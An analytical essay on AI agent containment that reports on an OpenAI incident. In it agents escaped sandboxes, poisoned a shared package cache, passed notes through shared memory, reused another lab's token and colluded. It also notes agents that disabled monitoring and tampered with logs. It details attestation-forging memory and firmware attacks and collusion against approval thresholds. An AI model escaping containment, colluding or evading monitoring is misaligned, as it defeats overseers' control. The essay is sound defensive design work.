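Containers on one machine usually share its kernel, so one kernel flaw can compromise them all. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a post by a Linux and container specialist, advises operators to stop running untrusted work on a shared kernel because new flaws appear so often. Configuration mistakes have a similar effect. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found in tests that advanced models can reliably escape sandboxes with common misconfigurations when prompted to try. Running each agent in its own virtual machine gives it a separate kernel, and OpenAI now requires this for high-risk code. However, virtual machines use more memory,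 start more slowly and leave operators with more kernels to update.

Virtual machines on one host still share its hypervisor and hardware. Even Airlock, which shields the gateway's memory from the host, runs the agent and its supervisor on the same processor. The payments company could add a second computer for the gateway at modest expense, but giving each of 20,000 agents its own would be far too expensive. An operator can get much of the benefit by moving only the gateway and the log to separate hardware, since these have to keep working when an agent's compartment fails.

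Someone who compromises a shared identity provider can get past every boundary that relies on it, and a shared store of secrets can give an intruder access to every system whose credentials it holds. At OpenAI, those systems included the monitoring tool. The payments company could use a separate identity provider for whoever administers the gateway and the log. It would then have two sets of accounts to create, check and close when people leave, and an intruder could get in through a forgotten account.

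A shared cache lets one workload supply files to others that use it later. During the July incident, an agent got the repository's cache to store the agent's own software under the name of a trusted test component. OpenAI found no evidence that another workload ran it, but the cache would have supplied it on request. Separate caches prevent this but download the same packages repeatedly. If 10,000 runs each need the same 500 megabytes of packages, a shared cache downloads that amount from outside once, while separate caches download five terabytes in total.

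Agents that never run at the same time can still communicate through a shared memory store, where they keep notes for later sessions. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication often began with an agent leaving a note for itself that others then found. Giving each agent a private memory avoids this, but each agent then has to relearn what others already know, and sharing that knowledge is often the reason for having a common store. As a compromise, a person or a separate program can approve notes before other agents read them, though this review takes time and may miss a harmful note.

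A build system turns source code into the software that many other machines run. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes two waves of self-spreading malware that targeted software development in May and June 2026. The first compromised more than 170 packages, and OpenAI confirmed that it affected two employees' devices. The second led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories. An operator can build the same program on two unrelated systems and compare the results, but this takes roughly twice the computing and requires builds that produce identical output every time.

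Separating agents within one company also doesn't prevent them from interacting with agents outside it. OpenAI reports that in a test run by the UK institute, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. Laboratories can also share suppliers, and one contractor's faulty test environment affected several laboratories.

Information can also leak through shared hardware without any common file or service. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how to stop a program from passing on the data it works with. He distinguished storage that another program can read, which would include OpenAI's message board, from covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as one program's effect on how busy the machine is. *Hello from the Other Side* (Maurice and colleagues, 2017) showed that two virtual machines in Amazon's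 cloud could exchange data without errors through a shared processor cache at more than 45 kilobytes a second. At that rate, 70,000 messages of 100 characters would take under three minutes. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated a covert channel between graphics processors in one server, the kind of hardware that runs AI models. Putting compartments on separate machines removes these channels but leaves more hardware idle. OpenAI's agents had a much easier channel, and neither OpenAI nor METR describes them using hardware this way.

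OpenAI's rebuilding also took time. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company halted some of its training after the incident. The pause also covered work other than separating services, so it gives only a rough idea of how long separation alone would take.

### A bad sandbox or an unavoidable weakness?

Many security specialists would blame how the containment was built. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI isolated its agents and then let all of them reach one component with network access, a classic failure of segregation. Security engineers have dealt with leaky sandboxes for over 30 years. Developers of modern web browsers, for example, assume that an attacker will eventually break the sandbox, and they limit the damage in advance. In Horatau's view, OpenAI didn't make that assumption,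 even though it was testing models trained to find and exploit weaknesses.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* makes a similar case. Its author runs Coder, which sells software development environments, so he has a commercial interest in better sandboxes. He scored OpenAI's environment from public information, using a published scale from 0 (no enforcement) to 4 (the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox). He gave the network boundary a 2, meaning that software enforced it but an operator could reconfigure it. Credentials scored 0 or 1. He couldn't score several other layers because OpenAI hadn't disclosed enough about them.

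A scale like this can expose a weak layer but can miss one that sandboxes share. When an operator combines several products, the scheme takes the highest score at each layer. A thousand sandboxes could each score 4 for separation from their host and still exchange messages through the same repository. The scheme would also need to assess which services the sandboxes share and what one sandbox can change in those services that affects another.

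Events at Modal, a cloud computing company, give some support to the idea that better isolation would have held. Agents took control of a Modal customer's container and used it as a base for the attack. Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief as saying that the platform itself was not compromised and that the customer had left an access point open to the internet. OpenAI gives the same account. But this is fairly weak evidence of how strong Modal's isolation is, because the agents already had what they needed in the container and may not have tried hard to get further.

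The opposing view is that an agent with no shared services would be of little use, because it needs packages, data or a way to deliver its results. Even an agent that needs none of these usually runs its model on the same servers as other agents. Each service can have unknown flaws, and a capable agent may find them before the operator does.

Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* goes further, arguing that attempts at control are futile and that policy should turn to defence. The incident doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because OpenAI had switched off important safeguards, as the article notes, and kept the tests running after an early warning.

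OpenAI's changes fit parts of both views. It removed Artifactory from the research environment, so Artifactory wasn't indispensable. But it still lets some high-risk workloads use a service that supplies cached internet content, because certain tasks need it. The company evidently expects to reduce what its compartments share without eliminating it.

Bad construction is the more convincing explanation for this incident. Agents didn't need a shared place to write, and the repository didn't need its own live connection to the internet. OpenAI could have removed both and still supplied packages, although somebody would have had to choose them in advance. It is less clear whether a narrower service would withstand agents that had months to study it.

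OpenAI or an outside group could help settle that by giving the same models the same tasks in three environments: one with the old kind of repository, one with a read-only repository that has no internet connection, and one with no shared package service. The experimenters would count how many agents affected another compartment or got out, and how many legitimate tasks the agents completed. If agents in the second environment did nearly all the useful work and stayed contained, the fault would lie mainly with the old design. If they still crossed between compartments, or if the restrictions made most tasks impossible, sharing itself would look like the harder problem to fix.

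Such a test would need many agents and a lot of time, because a sandbox that holds for an afternoon might not hold for longer. Getting from the first message to administrator access took 45 days in 2026, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked.

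## What happens when the enforcement layer or the hardware root is compromised?

An intruder who takes over the component that controls what agents can do, or the hardware beneath it, can defeat several boundaries without attacking each one. OpenAI never intended its package repository to have that role.

Suppose the payments company moves its gateway into a confidential virtual machine and copies the log to an outside service. The bank now accepts payment orders only from a gateway with a valid attestation. The table shows what an intruder gains by taking over each part while the others still work.

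| What the intruder controls | What fails together | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| The policy engine, which compares requests with the policy | Every decision on every payment | The outside log, which lets an auditor check the decisions again |
| The store of signing keys | Proof of who requested, approved or recorded anything | The isolation between agent and gateway, and log entries already outside |
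| The host | The company's ability to make payments at all | The secrecy of the gateway's memory, including the bank credential |
| The firmware | Isolation, the bank credential, new log entries and attestation | Earlier log entries, and possibly attestation under newer firmware |
| The chip's attestation key | The bank's ability to tell the gateway from an imitation | The policy check and isolation on the genuine machine |

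Compromising a deeper layer doesn't always cause greater losses. A thief who has only the attestation key can't open the genuine gateway, which continues to apply the policy correctly. But the thief could get the bank to trust an imitation gateway, and the bank may then send it secrets meant for the real one.

### One component that decides everything

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes dividing control of agents into five planes. A reasoning plane decides whether an action may go ahead. The other four enforce that decision through the network, identity systems, the computers that run the agents, and the data that agents may retrieve.

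Separate controls can miss a harmful combination of permitted actions, which is a good reason to put the decision in one place. An agent might read a confidential document, summarise it and email the summary to an outsider. The data controls would allow the read, and the network controls would allow the email. Only a component that tracks the whole session can block the combination.

Its compromise would also do the most damage. Tallam writes that it "would be catastrophic", because whoever controls this component controls every decision. The other four planes carry out the same orders, so one bad order can pass through all of them, even though they look like separate boundaries.

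One safeguard remains, because each plane still blocks orders that conflict with its own constraints. A firewall that allows traffic only to the company's bank would block a connection anywhere else, even if the reasoning plane had approved it. A company could extend this protection by keeping a few simple limits that the central component can't change, though someone would have to maintain them separately.

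Otherwise, Tallam relies on detection. The reasoning plane always gives the same answer to the same inputs, so an auditor can rerun its recorded decisions and find any that the policy doesn't support. This works only if the log is intact and the keys that protect it are outside the reasoning plane's control.

To test how well a log reveals tampering, Tallam deleted one record at random in each of 2,000 trials. As in Airlock's log, each record contained a fingerprint of the one before, and this exposed 88.2% of the deletions. The missed deletions were all of the newest record, which no other record referred to. Regularly signing the latest fingerprint exposed those too. The 88.2% figure overstates how well fingerprints alone would expose an intruder, who has most reason to delete the newest records. Abdollahi and colleagues report that audits after recent incidents found that some agents had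 disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

The damage from a stolen signing key depends on its owner's authority. In Tallam's design, a person can delegate authority to an agent, which can delegate part of it to another, and each signs the handover. Nobody can delegate a power they lack, and Tallam's test program rejected all 5,000 attempts to do it. A thief with a purchasing clerk's key could forge only instructions that the clerk had the power to give, but a thief with a key that signs policy changes could rewrite the rules. The tests simulated the agents and the four other planes, so they show that the logic works but not how well a complete system would withstand an attack.

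### How attestation works, and what a stolen key does

The bank can't inspect the company's server, so it judges the gateway from a signed report. Trust in that report begins with the manufacturer, which builds a secret into each chip. The chip derives its attestation key from this secret. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the manufacturer knows either the key or the secret, so it can issue a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip. A chain of signatures links the certificate to the manufacturer's root key.

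When the gateway's virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software loaded into it. The bank sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs a report containing that number, the fingerprint and the firmware version. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report.

A verifier (the bank itself or a service it trusts) then checks the report's signature and follows the certificates back to the manufacturer. It also checks that the firmware is recent and that the fingerprint matches the software the bank expects. If every check passes, the bank accepts the gateway's payment orders.

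*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes such certificates as almost impossible to forge under standard cryptographic assumptions. That holds only while the key stays secret. Someone who extracts the key can write a report with any fingerprint and any firmware version, and sign it just as the chip would. The verifier would then accept a machine that doesn't match its report, even after carrying out every check correctly.

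An attacker with one stolen key can deceive every verifier that accepts any genuine chip of that make. Suppose each of 100,000 chips has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing its key. There is about a 63% chance that at least one does. If the bank accepts only the company's own 20 chips, the chance falls to 0.02%. Attackers can also buy a server themselves and try to extract its key in private.

### The memory attacks of 2025

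Researchers showed in 2025 that such a theft was practical. Confidential virtual machines encrypt their memory, but the encrypted data still travels between the processor and the memory modules. Three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, used a device placed between a memory module and its socket.

Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, which The Hacker News (2025) reports came weeks later, extended the approach to the newer DDR5. WireTap targeted Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program. Battering RAM affected both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines. TEE.fail affected those two and Intel's TDX, which also protects whole virtual machines.

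These attacks require physical access to the server. Earlier work put the equipment's cost at about $170,000, but in *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They extracted the key that certifies Intel attestations from a fully updated machine, then signed attestation reports for unprotected software. SGX and TDX rely on the same Intel program to certify attestation keys, so extracting that one key broke attestation for both.

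*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, adds that a report with nonsensical fingerprints passed at Intel's highest trust level. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is any area of a computer that the hardware protects in this way.) Chuang and colleagues also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, so an AI workload could appear protected when it wasn't. They extracted signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's processors, which breaks secrecy and could also make false identities possible.

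Intel and AMD server processors share the underlying weakness that they encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted text until the encryption key changes. Someone watching the traffic can recognise repetitions and work out secrets from them. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this problem but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, and the server version raised that to a terabyte.

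Both companies replied that the security guarantees for these products don't cover physical attacks, and SC Media reports that neither intends to issue mitigations. Intel has said that an update can't change the memory encryption hardware, so existing machines will remain vulnerable.

This position is reasonable for a customer whose cloud provider guards its data centres, but it is of little use to someone who distrusts the person with access to the server. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this problem with BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions on protected hardware that is supposed to stop a dishonest operator from profiting by reading transactions early. An AI agent in a guarded data centre can't fit a device to the memory by itself, so these attacks threaten its containment mainly through a human accomplice, or through an operator who wants to fake the attestations.

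### A software attack on the root secret

A software-only attack is a more direct threat to containment, because an agent that has taken over a host could attempt it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) reports one against AMD's EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP.

AMD had designed these chips so that a flaw in old firmware wouldn't expose the keys of newer firmware. Each chip has a root secret. A one-way function H, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, turns it into a descending series of values:

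S₂₅₅ = root secret, S₂₅₄ = H(S₂₅₅), S₂₅₃ = H(S₂₅₄), and so on.

The attestation key for firmware version 6 comes from S₆, and the key for version 5 from S₅. Version 6 can compute the older key by applying H, but version 5 can't compute the newer one. If an intruder takes over version 5, the owner can install version 6 and get a key that the intruder doesn't have. The bank can then reject reports from version 5.

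Shen and Qin started with control of the host and its stored firmware, and extracted the chip's root secret. An attacker with this secret can compute the key for any firmware version and forge reports that make the machine appear updated. Installing new firmware doesn't restore trust in the chip, because every later key comes from the same secret.

AMD published a notice about the first step of the attack, which gains control of the chip's security processor. In April 2026 it replied that the second step, which extracts the secret, needed no action because it depends on the first, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. That answer isn't very reassuring, because the flaw is in code that AMD can't change after manufacture, and a chip remains compromised once someone has copied its secret. However, Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so it doesn't show that later generations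 have the same weakness.

Two other attacks from 2026, Fabricked and StackWarp, break SEV-SNP's protections in different ways. AMD has issued updates for flaws of this kind. If the root secret is safe, a verifier can require those updates by rejecting reports from older versions.

### The manufacturer and the verifier as shared causes

Every attestation from a given make of chip depends on the manufacturer, which signs the certificates and the firmware and may know the keys. AMD also manages the secrets behind a special attestation key for large cloud providers. A thief inside the manufacturer, or a government that can compel it, might be able to certify a machine that has none of the promised protections, and the verifier would see a valid certificate. Current designs don't appear to protect against a dishonest manufacturer, so buyers must rely on its reputation, its internal controls and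 the law.

The verifier can also have a common weakness. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) examines an open-source verifier called Trustee. Each kind of protected hardware reports in its own format, so Trustee has 11 modules to read and check the reports. The modules run in one program and share libraries such as OpenSSL, whose certificate-reading code has had serious flaws. A flaw in one module or library could let an attacker compromise the checks for every kind of hardware. A bank that accepted several makes of chip to avoid relying on one would still rely on this common code.

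TrustMee runs each module that checks hardware reports in a separate sandbox. The machine under inspection can even supply the module that checks its own report, because the verifier computes the module's fingerprint itself and its policy can require a module from a source the verifier already trusts. A flawed module can still give wrong results for the kind of hardware it checks, but it can't interfere with the other modules or reach the key that signs the verifier's results.

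This removes one common cause of failure but adds a smaller one, because all the checks now depend on the software that runs the sandboxes. Checks on Intel reports took about as long as in Trustee, and with faster cryptographic code, checks on AMD reports took less than 3 milliseconds longer. But TrustMee relies on the hardware's attestation being sound, so it would accept a false report signed with a stolen key.

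### Faulty updates, and whether to fail open or closed

A shared component can fail everywhere without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its monitoring software. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems.

CrowdStrike's analysis found that a new detection rule used 21 pieces of input when the software supplied only 20. The software tried to read the missing one from memory it wasn't allowed to access. Because it ran in the Windows kernel, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike hadn't released the update in stages. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand.

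The affected organisations had separate networks and administrators, but they had all let one supplier change privileged software on their computers. An intruder who controlled the supplier's update channel could have reached those computers too, and would probably have kept them running to avoid notice.

An operator should decide in advance what happens when the enforcement layer stops working. If the payments gateway fails open, payments continue without checks, so an attacker can get past it simply by crashing it. If it fails closed, no payments leave until it recovers, so the same attacker can stop the company's payments but can't send unchecked ones.

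Tallam's design fails closed by default. If an action must wait for a check and the check reports a failure, the action doesn't go ahead. Less sensitive actions may start before a slow check has finished, and the system tries to reverse them if the check then fails. That compromise is sensible for a change to an internal file, but a sent email can't be undone, and a bank may be unable to recover a completed transfer.

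Failing closed is the better default for most agents, because people can usually wait a few hours or do the work themselves. It is harder to justify where a delay could injure someone, or where a company no longer has staff who know how to do the agent's job. The payments company could stop the agent and let two employees arrange urgent payments with the bank by telephone. Those payments would need their own low limit, since an intruder might crash the gateway to exploit the telephone route.

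### What the remedies remove and what they leave

Using chips from different manufacturers helps only if the bank requires one gateway of each make to approve a payment, so that an attacker has to defeat both. If the bank accepts a report from either an Intel or an AMD machine, the attacker can forge whichever is easier. Requiring both protects well against a flaw like the one in AMD's Milan chips. It protects less well against physical attacks, because both makes have the same weakness in their memory encryption and one person in the server room could reach both machines.

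An outside log, like Airlock's ledger, keeps the record of past events out of the enforcement layer's control. But if the log service runs on the same make of protected hardware as the gateway, the two may share a flaw.

Rotating keys limits how long a stolen one is useful. If the company changes its bank credential every day, someone who copied it once has at most a day to use it. But an intruder who is still inside the gateway can read the new one. Rotation also doesn't help once someone has stolen a chip's root secret, and it makes the service that issues new keys another shared dependency.

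Staged updates work well against accidents. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1% of the machines that crashed, and stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Staging gives less protection against an intruder in the update channel, because a malicious update could behave normally until it had reached every machine. Staging also delays repairs, so the last machines to be updated stay exposed to a known flaw the longest.

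Physical security blocks the memory attacks, but ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is. Sakurai proposes that the organisation running the machines sign a certificate for each chip's permanent identity number. The verifier checks the usual report and then confirms that the chip has this certificate. A key stolen from an outsider's server fails this test, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to a chip that the organisation hasn't approved. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. The organisation can also revoke a compromised chip without waiting for the manufacturer.

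Intel offers a similar scheme for its own chips. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a register of chips and their locations. Its members may inspect a machine in person, and a majority must approve each addition. This costs more than Sakurai's scheme but avoids relying on a single organisation's claim about where its machines are.

Approving individual chips prevents an attacker from using just any server on the market. It doesn't stop a software attack on an approved machine, because reports forged with the secret from that machine's chip would carry an approved number. Sakurai also assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines, so the organisation's guards, staff and suppliers remain a shared cause of failure. Anyone who can approve a chip can also let in a false machine.

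## Does dividing authority among administrators survive collusion?

Somebody has to be able to change a gateway's policy, replace its keys and approve its hardware, and that person can misuse the power or have it stolen. The usual safeguard is separation of duty, which the payments company applies by requiring both administrators to approve a policy change.

### The case for division

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that a lock that needs two keys is stronger than a lock that needs one, because different people or organisations can hold the keys. A single accident, deception or breach of trust cannot then open it. They gave the bank safe-deposit box as one example.

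In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson described how businesses use the same idea. One employee authorises a purchase, a second records the arrival of the goods, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises payment. Someone who could do all four could order from a company that doesn't exist and then pay it, but when the steps are divided among four people, the same fraud requires a conspiracy.

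Clark and Wilson accepted that the method fails when employees collude, and noted that auditors routinely certify accounts on the assumption that they haven't. They still considered the method very effective against fraud in practice. Two-person approval applies the idea to a single step, and the second person may also notice an honest mistake.

A threshold scheme extends this to larger groups, so that any k of n key holders can approve an action. In the simplest version, the gateway collects k ordinary signatures and counts them. A threshold signature instead divides one signing key into shares, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. For k = 2, the key is the height at which a random line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives a different point on the line. Any two points are enough to find the line and therefore the key, but a single point is consistent with every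 possible key. Larger values of k use curves that take k points to determine.

Each holder then uses their own share to produce part of a signature, and the parts combine into one valid signature without anybody assembling the whole key. If the holders also generate the key jointly, no single machine ever contains it. A valid signature proves that k shares were used, but not that k people independently decided to sign.

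### How many corrupt administrators are enough

Suppose each administrator is corrupt with probability 0.01, independently of the others, where "corrupt" can include an honest person whose key a thief controls. Both administrators in a fixed pair are then corrupt with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

If the company has ten administrators and any two may approve, the chance that at least two are corrupt is

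1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.0043.

That is 43 times higher, although every change still needs two approvals. Ten people form 45 pairs, and any corrupt pair will do.

Companies accept larger pools because people fall ill and go on holiday. The table assumes that each administrator is available 90% of the time, again independently of the others.

| Who must approve | Chance that enough are corrupt | Chance that too few are available |
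|---|---|---|
| Both of a fixed pair | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 5 |
| Any 2 of 10 | About 1 in 230 | About 1 in 110 million |
| Any 3 of 10 | About 1 in 8,800 | About 1 in 2.7 million |
| Any 5 of 10 | About 1 in 41 million | About 1 in 6,800 |
| Any 8 of 10 | Less than 1 in 100 trillion | About 1 in 14 |

On these assumptions, any three of ten is an attractive rule because it is nearly as safe as the fixed pair and almost never leaves the company unable to act.

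High approval thresholds also make obstruction easier. If eight of ten administrators must approve a change, three acting together can block every change, including one that shuts down a misbehaving agent. A company would do better to let any one administrator stop the agent and require several to restart it.

### Colluders find each other

The arithmetic above assumes that colluders are two people who happen to be corrupt at the same time, but usually one person recruits the other.

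Suppose one administrator is corrupt and each colleague has a 5% chance of agreeing to join. In a fixed pair, the corrupt administrator can ask only one colleague and succeeds 5% of the time. Under the any-two-of-ten rule, he can ask nine, and the chance that at least one agrees is 37%. But if half of those who refuse also report the approach, his chance of finding a partner before anyone reports him falls to about 10%. Staff who feel safe reporting a colleague may therefore protect the company as much as requiring an extra signature would.

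People recruiting an accomplice start with a friend, a relative or someone who has already bent a rule for them. If each administrator has a 0.01 probability of being corrupt, and a corrupt administrator's usual partner would go along one time in ten, a fixed pair fails with probability 0.001. That is ten times the probability if the two acted independently.

A manager at a shared employer can pressure all ten administrators at once by ordering them to sign or threatening their jobs. If such pressure made all ten sign with probability 0.001, no threshold among them could bring the risk below 0.001. Common causes limit the reliability of duplicate pumps in the same way.

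### What is known about insiders who collude

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) report *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds by insiders that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $55,000 in the 51% of cases where one person acted alone, $125,000 in the 18% that involved two people, and $324,000 in the 31% that involved three or more.

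Collusion is therefore common among frauds that come to light, and more than half of those cases involve at least three people. But many of the co-conspirators were outsiders. Suppliers made up 29% and customers 11%, compared with 48% for other employees. A supplier who shares the proceeds usually has no approval rights, so these figures don't measure how often two approvers conspired.

ACFE suggests that losses are higher when people collude partly because they can bypass controls more easily together. That is plausible, though larger frauds may also need more people. The share of cases involving collusion ranged from 33% to 72% across regions, which is a good reason not to apply one figure to a particular company.

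In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan complained that many nuclear facilities plan for only one malicious insider, although conspiracies made up about a tenth of the crimes in one database they cited. In 1998, for example, a group of insiders at a large Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

Bunn and Sagan also describe the 2004 Northern Bank robbery in Belfast. The vault opened only if two managers worked together, so the robbers took hostages from both managers' families and forced the two to cooperate. They stole about £26 million. Background checks would not have helped, because the two-person rule could fail even if both managers were honest.

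All this evidence comes from detected cases. ACFE acknowledges that its data doesn't represent every fraud and that the true extent may never be measurable. Detected cases could understate or overstate the share of frauds that involve collusion, because colluders can cover for each other, but every extra participant is another person who might talk. For example, if insiders committed 1,000 frauds alone and 1,000 with partners, and investigators found 500 of the first kind and 250 of the second, a third of the detected frauds would involve collusion, compared with half of all frauds.

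The data also leaves out frauds that people abandoned for lack of a partner, and pairs of administrators who never considered fraud. ACFE's 49% therefore can't show that dividing authority fails half the time, and it can't replace the 0.01 in the arithmetic.

### The Akhter brothers

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, the two insiders in a recent US prosecution, were far from independent of each other. They are twins who worked for the same government contractor. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, the contractor served more than 45 federal agencies and dismissed both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025, after discovering that Sohaib had a criminal record. The brothers then deleted about 96 databases of government information over several hours.

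On 7 May 2026, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. According to trial evidence, Muneeb had earlier asked for the password of a person who had filed a discrimination complaint. Sohaib looked it up in a database and passed it on, and someone then used it to enter the complainant's email account. Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud on 15 April, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*.

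Other claims remain allegations. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) accused both brothers of conspiring until at least 25 February 2025 to steal government information as well as destroy it. Court documents also allege that one brother held personal records, including about 1.2 million email addresses. Sims, in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*, reports that the employer cut off Sohaib's access during the meeting but overlooked Muneeb's, and that Muneeb later tried to withdraw his plea.

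The case is only weak evidence about two-person approval, because one working account was apparently enough to delete the databases. If deletion had needed two accounts, and the employer had already closed Sohaib's, Muneeb would have lost his most likely partner. But the day before the dismissal, the twins could together have met a rule requiring approval from any two administrators. A company that divides authority should check which administrators are related and close a departing group's accounts at the same time.

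Both brothers had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015, so a better background check might have kept them out. It would do less against most insiders, since ACFE found that 88% of perpetrators had no known history of fraud charges or convictions.

### Nine keys within one company's reach

In March 2022, thieves took cryptocurrency worth about $600 million from the Ronin bridge, a service that moved assets between the Ethereum blockchain and the one used by the game Axie Infinity. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of the bridge's nine validators, computers that each held a signing key.

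Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of Ronin's nine validators. In November 2021 the Axie DAO, a community organisation with a fifth validator, gave Sky Mavis permission to sign on its behalf during a surge in users. The arrangement ended in December, but according to Ronin's notice *Community Alert: Ronin Validators Compromised* (2022), nobody revoked the permission. Attackers who got into Sky Mavis's systems could therefore obtain all five signatures.

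If each of nine keys had an independent 0.01 probability of being compromised, the chance of five or more being compromised would be about 1 in 82 million. Once one company could access five keys, the risk became the chance that someone would compromise that company. If that chance were also 0.01, the risk would be more than 800,000 times as high as with independent keys.

The theft required no collusion. The Axie DAO had shared its authority for an ordinary operational reason, and the bridge accepted five genuine signatures. Even without that leftover permission, the thieves would have needed only one key from outside Sky Mavis, although the five-of-nine rule seems to require five separate parties.

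Ronin later raised the threshold to eight, so someone with access to the same five keys would have needed three more. But any two validators going offline could then halt withdrawals. If each validator were independently offline 1% of the time, at least two would be offline at once about 0.3% of the time.

To assess a threshold, an operator should find the smallest number of people or organisations an attacker would have to corrupt, taking into account anyone who can reset a key, restore a backup or sign for someone else. That number was one for Ronin in March 2022.

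### Separate keys for separate programs

Designers also divide authority among programs, and the same count applies. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, August 2026) describes a protocol for AI agents that gives seven roles their own signing keys. It deals with failures that can occur after an approval, such as a compromised component changing a payment's recipient before it is sent, or a retry paying the supplier twice because the bank's reply was lost.

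The user signs a list of permitted actions. When the agent proposes one, the gateway ties the request to the current session, then reserves one use of the permission and issues a single-use token. The component that holds the credential for the outside service claims the token. Just before sending the request, it checks that the request is exactly the approved one and that conditions at the service still match the approval. If the reply is lost, the permission counts as used until the system can establish what happened.

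Separate keys limit the damage from a single theft. Someone who steals the key that confirms a user's presence can fake that confirmation but can't forge the user's original authorisation. The key that signs tokens is useless alone because each token must match an entry in a central store.

But Tong and colleagues list four compromises that would each break a core guarantee: the gateway, the central store, the user's authorisation key while it is valid, and the component that sends requests to the outside service. The guarantees also assume that the host is sound and that the operator has listed every route to the service. In tests where an attacker fully controlled the agent's proposals, AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests, but these tests didn't include a dishonest administrator. The prototype assumes that the maintainer, who controls the host,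 lists the routes to the service and defines the permitted operations, is trustworthy, so anyone who corrupts the maintainer needs no accomplice.

Moving the four critical parts to four machines with four administrators could make this worse. Any one of the administrators could then break a guarantee, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 4%, compared with 1% for a single maintainer. Dividing authority helps only when an attacker needs several of the pieces. If each part instead had its own pair of administrators who must both approve changes, the chance that both members of at least one pair are corrupt would be about 0.04%.

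### When the approvers are software agents

A company might let AI agents give some of the approvals, as the Five Eyes guidance suggests for actions with moderate stakes. Nobody can bribe agents or threaten their families. They also don't take holidays, so the company wouldn't need a large pool and could require all of them to agree.

If two approvers run the same model, however, an attacker may not need to recruit the second, because a request that fools one will often fool the other, as happened with Yang's language-model judges. Copies of a model may also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents ran with few safeguards, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how agents that review invoices would act. It is still a good reason to prevent approvers from exchanging messages with each other or with the agent they supervise.

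Using different models for the two approving agents doesn't help if the same administrator controls both. Someone who can rewrite both sets of instructions, or use both signing keys, can supply both approvals, and the log will show that two different models approved. If that administrator is corrupt with probability 0.01, the pair fails at least that often, which is 100 times as often as two independent administrators with the same probability would both be corrupt. The company should give each approving agent its own administrator, and neither administrator should have access to the other's agent or to a host that runs both.

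A person and an agent can make a good pair, since they tend to make different mistakes. That advantage disappears if the person also controls the agent's settings.

### Which remedies stop colluders, and which find them later

Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who performs a sensitive step, so that conspirators can't count on working together. If the company draws two approvers from its ten for each change, the chance that both are corrupt returns to 0.0001, and two particular conspirators are drawn together on average once in 45 draws. This prevents collusion only if a failed attempt has consequences, because conspirators who can quietly withdraw a request and resubmit it will eventually get the draw they want. They might also wait until most of their colleagues are away, as in August, and the pool of approvers is smaller.

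Rotation, which regularly moves people to different duties, mostly helps with detection. A replacement may notice what the previous administrator was hiding, and the prospect of being replaced may deter some people. ACFE reports a median loss of $65,000 at organisations with job rotation or mandatory holidays and $128,000 at those without, and a typical fraud lasted eight months instead of 12. This association may have other causes, because large organisations use rotation four times as often as small ones and have more of every other control too. Rotation also gives more people access over time, so a company that doesn't remove old permissions will have the same problem as Ronin.

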